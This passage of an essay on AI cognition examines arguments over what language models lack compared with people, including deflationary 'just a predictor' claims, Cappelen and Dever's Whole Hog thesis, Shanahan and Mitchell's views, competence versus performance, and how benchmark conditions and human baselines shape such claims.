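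These trials provide little evidence about the strongest models, which can't be tested this way because their training data includes text written after 1911. To test a large model, a company would have to train one from scratch on old text alone, and if it failed, that might be because much less text survives from before the cutoff. The choice of year also matters. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could build on that first step, while one with a 1901 cutoff could not.

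Hassabis's test is also an odd way to distinguish people from machines. Thousands of physicists had the same library in 1911, and only one of them produced the theory, after years of work and with help from others. If failing the test shows that a system lacks something people have, then nearly all people lack it too. The test makes more sense as a measure of the top of the human range, which is what Hassabis wants it for, and it does not identify anything that Paul has and the chatbot lacks.

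One of Hassabis's colleagues has tried to name the capacity behind it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction produces a new hypothesis to explain observations. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and could not have deduced its axioms, since deduction starts from axioms, so he must have jumped to them. A language model could plausibly carry out the deductions once it had the axioms, but in Zahavy's view it is "structurally incapable" of the jump. Burnell and colleagues list this ability, abductive reasoning, and also the discovery of new scientific knowledge, while the psychometric list includes neither.

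Zahavy published this in January 2026, and results later that year challenged claims of structural incapacity. In May an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress, because the system had introduced small new abstractions and had not merely searched by brute force. He added that the work also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. The November results that VentureBeat describes include a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which is clearly a new hypothesis in physics. However, people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so whether the framework counts against Zahavy depends on whether the central idea came from the researchers or the machine.

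## Two views that reject the search for a missing capacity

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of a leap like Einstein's, inferring a missing capacity from the way developers build them. Several psychologists and philosophers reply that nobody has shown any such lack, and that whoever asserts one has to prove it. The computer scientists Murray Shanahan and Melanie Mitchell object instead that a list of human capacities leaves out the main difference between people and models. Shanahan focuses on words such as "believes", which people first used about one another, while Mitchell thinks that models reach their results by processes unlike ours.

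### "Just" a predictor, "just" a machine

People who deny that language models think often say that a model is "just" something, such as a next-token predictor or autocomplete on steroids. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They complain that people who say this rarely specify which capacity a predictor is supposed to lack, and they ask them to name it and give evidence that it is absent.

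Hussain and colleagues use a deliberately silly comparison to reject the common argument that a system trained only to predict the next token can't be doing anything as complicated as reasoning. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, so by the same argument people are "just next-child producers", and yet people reason. A simple goal can produce a complicated system, because the system may acquire other goals and methods that serve the simple one. The people who wrote the training text had purposes, and a model that captured those purposes would predict their words better. Hussain and colleagues admit that evolution and training differ. For example, our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than any collection of text. They also point out that most models now receive further training, so it is often false that a model has learned only to predict.

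The comparison with evolution shows that the inference is invalid, but not that models reason. Evolution produced tapeworms as well as people, so we can't tell from the goal of a training process whether its product can reason, and we have to test the product to find out.

Other people say that a model is just a machine. In the strongest version of this claim, cognition is human by definition. Hussain and colleagues accept the logic but object that biologists learned a great deal once they stopped applying that definition to animals. A milder version sets a very high standard of evidence for machines, because people readily see minds in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also err in the opposite direction, often preferring a human adviser to an algorithm that is as good or better. They want the same standard applied to people and machines. In their view, anyone who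 reduces a model to its training goal should explain why the same reduction fails for people, and anyone who dismisses a model over an elementary error should remember that people fall for many illusions and fallacies.

A commentary in *Nature* that Salvaggio criticises uses equal standards to reach a much bolder conclusion. It applies the standard people use for human general intelligence, rather than perfection, and concludes that language models already have it. Hussain and colleagues make no such positive case. They also exempt researchers who document particular deficits, and philosophers who argue that handling symbols is not enough for meaning. Their rebuttal therefore does not apply to most of the entries on the lists by Hendrycks, Burnell and Fang, since those entries name a capacity and many come with a test.

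In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the logical point with simpler examples. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. They also consider a more careful critic, who adds that prediction explains everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, they say, the critic has granted that the system does these things. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed that the system doesn't do them, which was the point in dispute.

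This dilemma leaves out a neutral description. The critic and the defender can agree that the system receives a question and returns a correct reply, and still disagree about whether "understanding" explains anything about the reply that prediction does not.

### The argument from fragile performance

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take up that disagreement in *Deflating Deflationism*. They start from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's remark that if you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would never need to see them to conclude that they had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to change your verdict merely because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. They conclude that we should credit an apparently minded system with a mind unless we find a special reason not to. They then examine two arguments that claim to provide such a reason.

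A student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests, but no better than chance on tests that other instructors set. The tutor starts to wonder whether she has memorised the answers. The corresponding argument about models goes like this:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do reliably well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of this type.
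3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Step 3 doesn't follow if something else explains the failure better. For example, language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. Such a failure of performance need not mean a lack of competence.

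People also make systematic errors, but no one concludes that they can't reason. After studying a list with "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although it was Noah's ark. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel in how some models answered an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The models gave that answer even when the riddle was reworded to stress that the surgeon was a man. Like the people who say "two", they may have matched the question too quickly to a familiar one.

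The argument also depends on what the critic counts as the same type of task. If the rival explanation is that the training data contained similar problems, the critic has to say how different a new problem must be. Changing the names in a story leaves it nearly the same, and people also do better on familiar material. In Step 1, the critic can also define a capacity too narrowly or too broadly. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A definition of belief that includes this discomfort excludes any system without it, while a definition that requires only choosing between behaviours according to the situation includes a chess computer.

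These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Its conclusion is only that we should be less confident, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can reveal a missing capacity. One can also test the excuses. If tokens cause a model to miscount the letters in "strawberry", it should count correctly when spaces separate the letters. If it still miscounts, its defender needs another excuse, and each new one makes the simpler explanation, that the model can't count, more likely.

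### The argument from causal history

Other critics argue from how a model came to be or how it works. Grzankowski and colleagues describe two forms of this argument. In one, the mental explanation is unnecessary:

1. A model does something that in a person would be evidence of a mental state.
2. The model's training or mechanism fully explains what it did.
3. That explanation competes with the mental one, so accepting the first means giving up the second.
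4. It is also the better explanation.
5. The behaviour therefore gives us no reason to credit the model with the mental state.

Step 3 often fails. Most people accept that neurons and thirst can both explain why someone reaches for a glass. Similarly, describing a model as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens need not rule out that it reasons. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and varied training text includes many such problems. The model may fail to learn arithmetic from them, but the training goal doesn't make that failure inevitable.

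Step 4 usually rests on the claim that the mechanical explanation is simpler because it needs no mental states. But matrix multiplication would explain any output equally well, so it can't be used to predict which one the model will give. Suppose a model correctly says that a girl will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see someone move it. If the model can work out what other people believe, it should also do well on very different stories about mistaken beliefs, whereas knowing that it multiplies matrices doesn't help us predict how it will do. A critic who expects it to fail on those stories is relying on a more specific idea worth testing, that the model matches surface patterns.

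Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the argument works better against reports of experience. The training text is full of people describing pains and pleasures, which is plausibly enough to fully explain why a model produces such descriptions, whether or not it feels anything.

The other form of the argument holds that the behaviour is evidence of a mental state only in things with the right history or construction, and that language models do not have the right one. Emily Bender and her co-authors argued that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Both premises are difficult to establish. A model that learns from human ratings may well come to represent what the raters want. The critic also needs a theory of the mental state in question to show that a certain history or a body is necessary, and specialists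 disagree about such theories.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people's readiness to credit models with minds is evidence, though scientific findings can overturn it. This evidence is strongest for states that require little, such as belief, desire and knowledge. On an account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that represents rain and plays the usual part in producing action, such as sending someone who wants to stay dry to fetch an umbrella. A system could meet this condition without feeling anything. They advise far more caution about conscious experience, which seems to require much more. They claim only that Fodor's account picks out something real that a model might share, not that it covers everything in human belief. Research on a model's internal workings and behaviour is still needed to find out whether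 it has such states, even if people habitually say that it "believes" things.

### ChatGPT as a complete agent

Cappelen and Dever go much further. They tentatively argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis. They accept that ChatGPT can't do everything people can, such as hop on one foot, and they leave consciousness out of their book.

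Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that anyone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France can see that it understands the question and answers it. They then rely on links between mental abilities. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Choosing actions that serve a goal takes reasoning. They conclude that ChatGPT, in answering correctly, is an agent that believes, wants and reasons. They treat each link as good evidence rather than as a definition, so they are unmoved by thought experiments about mindless things that behave like us. In the same way, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we take him for the murderer, even though we can imagine a story in which he is innocent.

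Cappelen and Dever support the observation by arguing that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They would put our reliability well above 99 per cent, since hardly anyone believes that a refrigerator has one. A counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies from simple rules and fooled some of its users. Cappelen and Dever answer that the illusion was brief, whereas people have now talked with language models at enormous length. But our good record comes almost entirely from telling people and animals apart from things that don't talk, such as trees and refrigerators. Our record with machines that hold a conversation is short and includes the mistakes people made about ELIZA.

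Marta and Paul would also have trouble with the observation, because it uses words they agreed to give up. Without "understands", the observation is only that a question goes in and a correct reply comes out, which Paul never denied. Cappelen and Dever also say that if a model knows the capital of Spain, one should expect it to answer other geographical questions correctly. Paul could check this with questions that he and Marta write.

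Critics usually respond by naming something that a mind needs and ChatGPT lacks, which Cappelen and Dever call the Game of Lacks. They sometimes reply that the missing thing isn't necessary. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, for example, argued that language models can't assert anything, because nobody can sanction a thing that has no interests. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking whether speakers need to be open to sanctions, and they insist that any proposed requirement fit the whole range of human beings, including people with unusual senses, interests and ways of life. At other times they reply that the thing is present in an unfamiliar form, as when a model has contact with the world through text written by people who perceived it.

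They also reverse the critic's argument. If the murderer must have owned a gun, and Smith has signed a confession, we should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, if answering questions requires a concept of truth, and ChatGPT plainly answers questions, then it has a concept of truth. They say this works only when the evidence that the model answers questions is stronger than the evidence that it lacks the capacity. It often is when the critic has only a general doubt, but this is much less likely when someone has measured the lack. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and being sure that it answers questions doesn't change that score.

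Cappelen and Dever could say that people with severe amnesia still have beliefs and desires, so a mind doesn't need that kind of memory. This would be a good defence of the claim that ChatGPT has a mind, but they would be conceding that ChatGPT lacks something most people have. That difference partly answers the question of what people can do and models can't. The case against "just" arguments shows where critics have been vague, and Grzankowski and colleagues add a reason to start from a more generous assumption, but neither is a strong reply to a critic who has named a capacity and tested for it.

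### Words far from home

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asks whether a person and a system built on a language model "know" a fact in the same sense when they give the same answer. In the example, Alice asks which country lies south of Rwanda, and both Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, reply "Burundi". Bob knows who is asking and wants to tell her something. He could also look for himself, consult a book, ask an expert or debate the answer with friends. BOT, as Shanahan describes it, can do none of this. The model inside it produces likely continuations of text, and "Burundi" is a likely continuation of Alice's question, just as "little star" is of "Twinkle twinkle". Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs about the world in the fullest sense only if it can update them in light of evidence from that world.

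In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he did not mean that a language model is just a predictor and could never have beliefs. Many readers had understood him that way, and he regrets some of his wording. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he asks how people should use the word "believes" and makes no claim about what belief ultimately is. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "believes" is sometimes the wrong word for a system, even when it would suit a person who said the same thing.

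In his view, the word "belief" fits better as a system gains abilities. It is misleading for the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a system, although one can speak of the knowledge the model encodes. The word fits a simple chatbot somewhat better, because the chatbot takes turns in a conversation. It fits better still for systems that take in images, then for systems that fetch web pages or run programs, and best for robots, or characters in simulated worlds, that see and move about. It therefore fits chatbots that search the web and run code better than it fit BOT.

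Shanahan also describes a scene in which people ordinarily use the word "belief". You ask someone whether the pot over there is full of water, and they walk over, look in and tell you. Anyone can observe whether a system does this, and it would make a good S′ for Marta and Paul: *asked whether a pot in the next room is full, this system finds out, and then acts on what it found, as often as an adult does.* A text-only chatbot would fail, but a robot with a camera might pass. So part of Shanahan's view can go on a list of capacities, though some of these capacities depend on equipment. A person in bed with only a telephone can't look into the pot either, but nobody doubts that this person has beliefs about it.

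Cappelen and Dever raise objections of this kind. They doubt that all human beings share one "form of life", Shanahan's term for the common background of human understanding, and they say many people are too dogmatic to revise their beliefs properly. The second objection fails because Shanahan requires only an ability, and a dogmatic person who looks into an empty pot will normally notice that it is empty. Their better reply is an example in which ChatGPT is told that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. It puts the chance of drawing a red marble at 99.9 per cent, then lowers it to zero when told that the marble drawn was small. They argue that being told things is one way to learn facts, and that people learn much of what they know that way. But ChatGPT in this example can't look in the bag if the speaker might be lying. It can only ask for more testimony, which Cappelen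 and Dever think is enough.

Shanahan discusses SayCan, a robot that can help clear up a spill. A language model suggests steps, such as finding a sponge, and a separate part of the system uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are possible at that moment. Even with this equipment, Shanahan is cautious about saying that the robot understands, partly because it uses language for so little, and partly because its language model learned words from text rather than by living among other speakers. Researchers can measure how much a robot does with language, and better robots will do more. Unless the way the model learned words affects what the robot does, it bears only on whether we should use the word "understands", which is the question Shanahan says he is asking.

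Shanahan's later paper on consciousness, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), considers chatbots of early 2024 without images, tools or memory between conversations. An operator could pause such a system between two tokens for any length of time without changing its reply. A brain, by contrast, has to keep pace with the world. If a cook could pause mid-task, the pan would boil over. One can describe this difference too without mental vocabulary, though a system that controls a robot also has to keep up with events. Shanahan sees a strong case against extending the language of consciousness to disembodied systems, but also a case for it, since people in every culture have talked of ghosts, spirits and gods. ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reports that in a London lecture that May he applied Wittgenstein's approach to agents that run around the clock.

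Some words for what people do may apply to language models more readily than others. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that talking with a chatbot is real conversation, not a simulation of it, without crediting the chatbot with consciousness or intentions. On this view, "converses" might describe a system accurately even if "believes" still needs a caveat.

### The horse that counted

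Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with what produces the answers than with words. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms. She believes AI researchers should borrow the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, which, like AI, can't explain themselves.

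Her cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who became famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and naming composers by tapping a hoof. People suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official investigation that year found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. By 1907 Pfungst had concluded that Hans couldn't count. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression, which questioners made even when they tried not to.

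Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, sets out six principles for avoiding such mistakes.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Beware of your own tendency to see human traits | What looks like a smile on a monkey is a sign of terror |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations | Pfungst hides the questioner's face |
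| Vary the test items | Letter puzzles with a rearranged alphabet |
| Ask how the system gets its answers | Solvers state the rule they used |
| Separate competence from performance | Infants who don't search for a hidden toy may still know that it exists |
| Study errors, and value negative results | GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an improbable string of words |

Mitchell thinks the second principle is perhaps the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it. She gives an example from psychology. In 2007, researchers reported that young infants prefer a puppet that helps a climber up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and found that infants chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. One of the original researchers disputed this with new experiments in 2015, and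 in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of exchange is common in psychology and rare in AI.

She and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to puzzles like this one: if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? They then gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with some letters of the alphabet reordered, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. This strengthens the argument from fragile performance, because the models' failures can't be excused as lapses that people share. The models included GPT-3 and are now old, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any present difference between people and models.

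Following the fourth principle, Mitchell's group used puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. When three leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, got it right, they did so about 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the idea behind them. Some rules relied on the sizes of the numbers that stood for colours.

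Those numbers complicate the comparison. People saw colours, while the models received rows of digits because they did badly with images. A person who received only digits might also notice that 8 is greater than 3, so a fairer test would give people the digits too. Even so, the study shows how one can observe a difference in process without examining the network's internals. Two solvers with the same score can be following different rules, which give different answers to the next puzzle.

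Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model's strategy can't be general merely because it differs from ours. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point with a character they call Clever Mathematician, who does most of his mathematics by watching his colleagues' faces. When he starts to draw a line and sees their eyes light up, he continues. Unlike Hans, he can prove lemmas and use them to prove theorems, and Cappelen and Dever conclude that at some point he is simply a mathematician. Pfungst's method would still be informative, because he may prove nothing in front of people who know no mathematics. In that case, the capacity belongs to him and his audience together, just as an ability can belong to a system and not to the language model inside it.

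### Where the views part

Suppose that the chatbot that seated Marta's guests does as well as the volunteers on new problems, but falls far behind them when the guests have code numbers instead of names, a change that hardly affects the volunteers. Anyone compiling a list of missing capacities would ask which capacity failed, perhaps memory or reasoning with unfamiliar material. Grzankowski and colleagues would first ask whether the tokenizer had split the code numbers into awkward tokens. Cappelen and Dever would say that the chatbot still makes plans, as people do despite their lapses. Mitchell would ask how it had been solving the problems with names, and Shanahan would ask whether it could find out that a chair was broken.

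They can all accept the result, but they differ partly in what they expect of tests that nobody has run. Cappelen and Dever expect a system that answers well to have whatever answering well requires. Hendrycks and Burnell would give no score without a test, and Mitchell suspects that a success has some other explanation until controls rule that explanation out. Further experiments can show whose expectations are more accurate, and the answer may vary by capacity.

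They also disagree about whether the process matters when the results are the same. Cappelen and Dever say that their conclusions don't depend on any details of how ChatGPT works inside. Mitchell wants to know the process because it helps predict where a system will fail, so she would have less reason to care about it if a model matched people on every test anyone could devise. Burnell and colleagues could still refuse to call what that model does reasoning, because they set a condition on how a system reaches its answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That description fits this disagreement better than the one about untested cases.

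Finally, these writers are not all discussing the same kind of system. Cappelen and Dever defend ChatGPT, while Shanahan's strictest remarks concern a bare model that does nothing by itself. A system that saves notes and looks things up could fail Hendrycks and colleagues' memory test, which doesn't allow such tools, and still do some of the checking that Shanahan found missing in BOT.

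## What a precise statement of the difference has to fix

The kind of system is only one of the details that people leave out when they say what language models lack. A claim that others can check has to fit a template like this: *at date D, people of group H, under conditions C, achieve result R at rate p; systems of type M, under the same conditions, do so at a rate of no more than q.*

The loose claim that models cannot reason can be made more precise by filling the blanks with results from Mitchell's grid puzzles, where *p* is about 90 per cent for people who state the intended rule and *q* is about 70 per cent for the models. Part of that gap may come from giving the models digits instead of colours, and few people would say that 70 per cent shows an inability to reason. Filling the blanks differently can make the same claim clearly true or clearly false.

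### The model or the whole system

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there, which is a fair sample of what people call reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results from September 2026 for the same model. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with a program that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with a program that preserved its hidden working from one move to the next and condensed long histories. At a low-effort setting the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9 per cent score.

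The claim that Astra could not reliably work out the rules of a new game was true that month when the model ran in one program and false when it ran in the other. ARC Prize publishes both scores. The plainer program treats every company's model alike, while the other lets a model use the features its developer designed for it. The second program is arguably closer to human conditions, since a person playing the game remembers what they had in mind a moment ago.

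Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who proposed the ten faculties, argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product in use. They add that the human brain has modules too. But they admit that the intelligence examiners credit to a model then depends on the program around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that looks up the date of a battle online shows that it can search but gives no evidence that it remembers the date. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

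Even then, the comparison may not be fair. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run programs, and the model wrote maze solvers and simulations of moving guards. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Giving them an interpreter would have changed little, because most people can't program.

The calculator objection assumes that a tool is outside the person who uses it, which some philosophers deny. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a notebook someone reliably consults can serve as memory and should count as part of that person's cognitive system. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's stored notes would be part of its memory.

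A claim can be clear without settling that argument. Paul watched a chatbot with its tools, so his claim is about the system. Someone who says that training on text can't produce reasoning is talking about the network, and should test it with the tools switched off. Lin recommends that any description of a capability specify the surrounding program, the tools and the rule for picking tokens.

### Which people

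The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of mathematics tests whose hardest level is Tier 4. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen") (henry, 2026), most of the people who wrote its questions are professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on a short research project in their own field and condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check. Research in Poland (2025) reports that people in the project believe no mathematician could solve all 50 questions.

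When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. A specialist who could answer only the question they wrote would score 2 per cent, and an ordinary adult would almost certainly score nothing. The model was therefore far below what the question writers would score together, but above nearly everyone alive.

A comparison with people can depend heavily on how the human baseline is defined, as ARC Prize's baseline shows. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles. For each level of a game, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline leaves out players who did not finish, so it is stricter than a median over everyone who tried. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve all of the games, which can be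 true even if no single player solved every one.

Burnell and colleagues limit their sample to adults who have finished secondary school because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire only by growing up and going to school. Gopnik compares models with young children. The right comparison group depends on the question. Someone deciding whether a model can replace a mathematician needs to compare it with mathematicians. But the claim that people reason and models don't is about people in general, including those who are bad at mathematics, so it calls for a comparison with ordinary adults.

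### Under the same conditions

Psychologists separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on one occasion under particular constraints. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define both without the word "knowledge", so that the definitions can apply to a machine. Performance is how closely behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect a language model of succeeding without competence, but almost never ask whether a model that failed had the competence and something else interfered.

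They call this neglect auxiliary oversight. It means taking a failure as proof that a capacity is missing, when something outside that capacity may have caused the failure. It is one of two forms they describe of anthropocentric bias, their term for judging models by human standards without good reason.

In sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, the reader has to match a verb to a distant subject. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did this better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The claim that models cannot follow nested grammar was therefore true only under test conditions that it did not specify.

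Other causes of failure are less obvious. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied", both by asking which sentence was better and by checking which one the model gave the higher probability. The probabilities often showed more grammatical skill than the answers, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task. A model may also need more computation than the test allows. An experimental model that can repeat its internal steps had to complete a sentence saying what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Small networks that have learned a general method of modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, can keep making mistakes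 until further training removes the answers they memorised earlier.

Researchers disagree on the same issue over Mitchell and Lewis's letter puzzles, in which models did much worse once the alphabet was rearranged. Taylor Webb and colleagues reply that the rearranged puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People must count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. If Webb's group is right, the models were weak at counting rather than analogy. Researchers could check this by giving the models an interpreter, or by asking them only for the next letter in the new order.

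A precise comparison between people and models has to specify whether both get the same wording or the same information. Models that miscounted the r's in "strawberry" got the same question a person would, but only a person sees the separate letters. Burnell and colleagues describe taking in text as tokens as a form of perception that people don't have and that loses detail, including spelling. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar problem with sums such as 100100100 + 999999, where the model receives common runs of digits as single units. The model's arithmetic improves greatly when researchers reduce this grouping problem. Given the same wording, people counted the letters in a written word better than some models did, but only a test with the same information would show whether people are better at counting.

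Psychologists who study animals have made this mistake before. Voudouris and colleagues describe early studies in which researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs searched badly, and the researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and they had followed it instead of the reward. Other tests now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

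Both critics and defenders of language models can use the distinction between competence and performance to support their side. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that people have used it to dismiss language models as records of how speakers happen to talk, with no bearing on their underlying competence. In his view, this dismissal may be premature. Defenders can stretch "ideal conditions" to excuse any failure. The remedy in both cases is to write down the conditions before the test. Even then, attributing a failure to a condition doesn't help users who can't avoid that condition. For example, a model that miscounts letters because it always receives ordinary text as tokens will keep miscounting them for users who need a count.

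### The result or the process

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism. It means concluding that a model's method can't be general only because it differs from the one people use, even when the model does as well as they do. Whether the method should matter at all depends on what goes in the blank for the result.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system works out, such as the sum of two numbers. The algorithmic level is how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. The implementational level is what carries out the steps, such as neurons or silicon. Two people who add 48 and 27 match at the computational level because they get the same sum, but they differ at the algorithmic level if one carries a ten and the other adds 50 and 25. Burnell and colleagues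 place their taxonomy at the computational level.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that this level is not enough. He begins with an improved version of Turing's test, on which a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In his thought experiment, a team with unlimited time writes down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, and a machine stores them all. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one and types its next line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It converses for an hour as well as the team could, but it only looks things up, and Block concludes that it isn't intelligent. If he is right, two systems could be alike in everything they do and could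 do, even though only one of them is intelligent.

In reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, and that its inner process is irrelevant. The disagreement matters less in practice for real systems, because nobody could build the machine. If an hour's typing comes to 10,000 characters and the keyboard has 50, there are 50 to the power of 10,000 possible conversations, a number with nearly 17,000 digits. Only a small fraction would be sensible, but they would still far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Any real look-up table would therefore have gaps that someone could find by asking new questions.

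Block uses his machine to rule out certain processes, but he leaves many others open and doesn't conclude that a system must work as people do. He imagines Martians who converse, trade and write for our journals, but whose psychology differs from ours as two engineers' designs might. One design could reason directly in English, and the other could first translate English into a logical notation. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent because of this difference. Millière and Rathkopf take a similar view of addition. A network that had learned a general method would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, but one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not.

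Requiring a human-like process would have serious drawbacks. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes from experiments on several tasks that models process language in strikingly different ways from people, even where they match or surpass human performance. So anyone who requires the human process has to say that models lack English grammar, which even their critics grant them. The claim that models cannot reason might then be true, but we could no longer use it to predict any mistake. Worse, if the definition includes the brain's physical make-up, models are ruled out from the start, and no experiment could show otherwise. For this reason Millière and Rathkopf would keep claims about process at the algorithmic level.

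A more modest requirement is that the system contain certain information and use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains how to check this with a story about a boy, Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, someone moves it to a green one. A model may answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard only because the story was in its training data. But a researcher can train a small classifier to find, in the network's internal activity, where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. If the classifier succeeds, the network contains the information, though it may not use it. If changing that activity to represent "green" then makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the model probably uses the information. Researchers have little evidence of this kind, partly because they need a model's weights to get it, and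 companies keep those private for most leading models.

### How often

"Cannot" implies a success rate of zero, but actual rates are often between zero and 100 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code. It was right 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It would therefore be wrong to say that GPT-4 could not decode the messages, though misleading to say simply that it could. People also read what they expect to read, as when they miss a typo, but seldom to this extent. Reasoning models do far better on such codes, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them. The difference is one of degree, in that models depend more than people do on the answer being a probable piece of text.

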